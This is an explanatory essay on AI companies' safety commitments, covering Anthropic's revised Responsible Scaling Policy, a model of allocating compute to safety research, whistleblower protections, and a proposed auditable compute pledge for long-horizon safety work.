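Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set capability levels that would trigger stricter safeguards. The company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A pause would have given safety researchers time, so the pledge was among the strongest formal protections any frontier company offered them.

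Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of the policy commits the company to delay development in only two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead with such a model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the model is safe or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay development until it matches them.

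Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. Others would continue, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In a post accompanying the change, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons:

- Its tests often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial remained ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time it ended.
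- The federal government had done little about AI safety, although Anthropic had hoped that evidence of dangerous capabilities would lead to action.
- One company probably could not achieve some of the later safeguards alone. A report from the research organisation RAND had called the highest level of security "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

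Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They add that the pledge was weaker than many people believed. Since the second version of the policy, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and on balance preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. But they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

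In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. Those decisions presumably included taking a job at Anthropic. He called the new version of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. So the company could withdraw the pledge without anyone else's consent, and when it did, it mainly lost people's trust. The pledge lasted two years and five months, while OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Publishing the pledge in a policy may have helped it last longer, but no crisis seems to have tested it, since Anthropic is not known to have paused training under it.

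The three revisions that followed by the end of May did not all loosen the rules. In April Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). The policy still seems to affect what the company does. In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's short Swedish summary, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

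Later that month, Anthropic delayed its next training run, which gave its safety researchers more time. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary. Nine months earlier, the company had given up the rule that might have required it.

### What a fixed rule costs

Anthropic found that a precise rule can get in the way of good work. Its first policy required it to test its models at least every three months. It once missed the deadline by three days because its teams were trying to get better results, and it found that the schedule pushed them to test often rather than well. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. Testing takes up staff who are also needed for long-horizon research, so a badly chosen safety rule can take time away from safety research.

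A fixed share of compute could be wasteful too. In some years the best safety projects might need few chips, and the company would have to leave the rest of the reserved chips idle or use them on weaker ideas. It also has to choose the share before anyone knows how much extra safety compute helps. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimated the loss from choosing early.

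In Gan's model, a regulator sets how one company divides its compute, to make a permanent loss of human control less likely. The regulator may reduce the value of the services customers receive during the period by at most 11.5 percent, and may delay any advance in capability by at most 12 months. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

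If s is the safety share, the company builds up safety knowledge at a rate of

y(s) = ½ + ½ √(s / 5%)

relative to the rate at the starting share of 5 percent. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The regulator can raise safety's share of compute to 14.8 percent by taking compute from customers. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 58 percent. Using more of the safety compute early and less later lowers it to about 51 percent for the same loss of services, because knowledge gained early reduces more of the danger still to come.

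Gan then supposed that the regulator must fix constant shares before learning how well safety research works. He tried 13 cases, which differed, for example, in how productive the research is and whether its results carry over to stronger models. In each case he compared the regulator's choice with the constant shares that a fully informed regulator would have chosen from the same options. In the ten cases where safety work did not also advance capability, committing early raised the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points.

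The loss from committing early is so small because the regulator already knows how much customers will lose under each division of compute, and the best feasible division is nearly the same however productive safety research turns out to be. If safety work also makes models more capable, the loss from committing early rises to as much as 5.9 points in the main case. Capability then advances faster, so customers lose less from a given safety share, and an informed regulator would have used this saving for more safety work.

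Gan chose the model's numbers to match a scenario and did not estimate them from data. Most of the risk figures come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo now runs. The model has one company with no goals of its own, a rival represented only by a 12-month deadline, and a regulator who can see and enforce how the company uses its chips, which no outsider can do today. Committing to a constant share gives up little in the model, but even the best constant share leaves a catastrophe more likely than not.

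The result weakens the objection that nobody knows enough yet to choose a fixed share. It also suggests that a pledge should exclude work that makes models more capable and should provide the compute early, which OpenAI's wording did not require.

### Laws that protect leaving and speaking

A written promise depends on someone inside the company being able to reveal a breach. Insiders spoke up about OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge, and the law can make speaking up less risky. California's ban on non-compete clauses leaves researchers free to join a competitor, which preserves their ability to threaten to leave.

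SB 53 bars large AI developers from retaliating against employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. Employees can report to California's attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with the authority to act, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities, but probably not a pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon.

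The law also gives little protection to a researcher whose team has lost its chips, because a budget cut is rarely a specific and substantial danger. She would have more protection if her company had included a share of compute for safety research in the plan that SB 53 requires it to follow. Failing to provide the chips could then break the law, and a covered employee could report it. Even then, the law might not protect her if she spoke to a journalist or an outside safety group. OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 made colleagues nervous about such contacts.

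Anthropic's stock market listing provides some further protection. American securities law forbids a listed company to retaliate against staff who report suspected fraud on its investors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays rewards for information that leads to large penalties. If Anthropic told investors that a certain share of its compute went to safety, employees who knew this was materially false could report it to the SEC. This gives a company a reason to report such figures accurately, but also a reason not to publish them.

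Company policy can help as well. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that stops them from raising safety concerns. It also gives most staff the unredacted versions of its risk reports, partly so that they can object if the public version leaves out too much. Formal rules give employees information and some legal protection, and the company has to worry about what employees might do with that information. This works only while employees believe they can object and keep their jobs.

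### A compute pledge that outsiders could check

A pledge that avoided the weaknesses of OpenAI's could have five terms. The figures are illustrative.

1. Total. At least 1 percent of all the computing power the company uses, including the chips that serve customers, goes to long-horizon safety research. Misuse filters, tests before a release and monitoring of the company's own agents do not count.
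2. Schedule. The minimum applies in every quarter for four years. The company may make up a shortfall in the following quarter but no later.
3. Decision-maker. The head of long-horizon safety research chooses the projects. Only the full board can lower the minimum, and it must announce the change six months in advance.
4. Reporting. The company labels each computing job when it starts and publishes the share after each quarter. An outside assessor sees the full accounts, examines a sample of jobs and publishes whether it agrees with the figure.
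5. Remedy. If the company misses the minimum and does not make up the shortfall in time, it pays the market price of the missing chips to a fund for outside safety research. The fund is a party to the contract, so it can sue.

A promised share of all compute is safer than a share of research compute, because the company could shrink its research total by relabeling some research as product work. One percent of Anthropic's compute over the next year would cost it about $700 million. If it promised that share and provided a tenth less, it would owe the fund about $70 million. SB 53 allows a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, which would hardly matter to a company deciding whether to move that much compute.

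The reporting term would require new records of compute use. According to Anthropic's filing, which Gan quotes, the company plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Gan also notes that its 6 percent estimate for safety relied on best-effort labels. The outside assessors whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could check better labels. Anthropic's board has a committee on safety and risk, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and the assessors could report disagreements to it before publishing them.

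The pledge doesn't specify whose compute would be cut to provide more for safety research. Gan estimates from Anthropic's accounts that paying customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Because most of the spending went elsewhere, his model favours taking the extra compute from capability research, where safety researchers have their most useful allies.

### Writing terms down while leverage lasts

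Researchers may have more leverage now than they will once AI agents do more of their work and wealthy early employees have left, which is a reason to use that leverage to secure written terms.

Suppose a group of researchers can win $100 million of safety compute a year as long as the company fears losing them, with a 30 percent chance each year that this fear disappears for good. Over four years they can expect 100 + 70 + 49 + 34, or about $253 million. They might instead accept a written promise of $80 million a year, which is less because the company would want something in return for giving up its freedom to change course. With a 10 percent chance each year that the company stops keeping the promise for good, they can expect 80 + 72 + 65 + 58, or about $275 million.

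If the chance of a breach is 20 percent a year, the written promise is worth only about $236 million, and the researchers would do better to rely on their leverage. With these numbers, written terms are worth having if the yearly chance of a breach is below about 15 percent. A contract with a party that can sue might meet that standard, but a policy that the company can quickly rewrite probably would not. A breach is also less likely if the researchers could still walk out.

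One objection to a guaranteed minimum is that it may become a ceiling. If a team already gets 1.5 percent of the company's compute, managers could use a guarantee of 1 percent to justify cutting its share to that level. The same could happen if Anthropic committed to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, as Williams and Freund suggested it could. The contract could forbid the share from falling below the previous year's average, but managers would then hesitate to raise it in a good year because they could never reverse the increase. A low minimum is most useful to teams that would otherwise get almost nothing.

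Relabelling is harder to prevent. A company that read its commitment as broadly as Jason Kwon read the OpenAI pledge could count monitoring its own agents as long-horizon research. Outside assessors could catch the obvious cases by examining a sample of jobs. They would struggle with work that makes a model both easier to control and better at its tasks, because honest experts disagree about how to label it. Gan's model suggests that a fixed share is most costly in those cases.

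Safety researchers would also be tempted to stretch the definition. Once a company has reserved chips for one kind of work, anyone short of chips has a reason to describe their project as that kind, including a safety team with a deadline for the next release. To find out whether the reserve is still used for long-horizon research, an assessor would have to check the projects using it, whoever proposed them.
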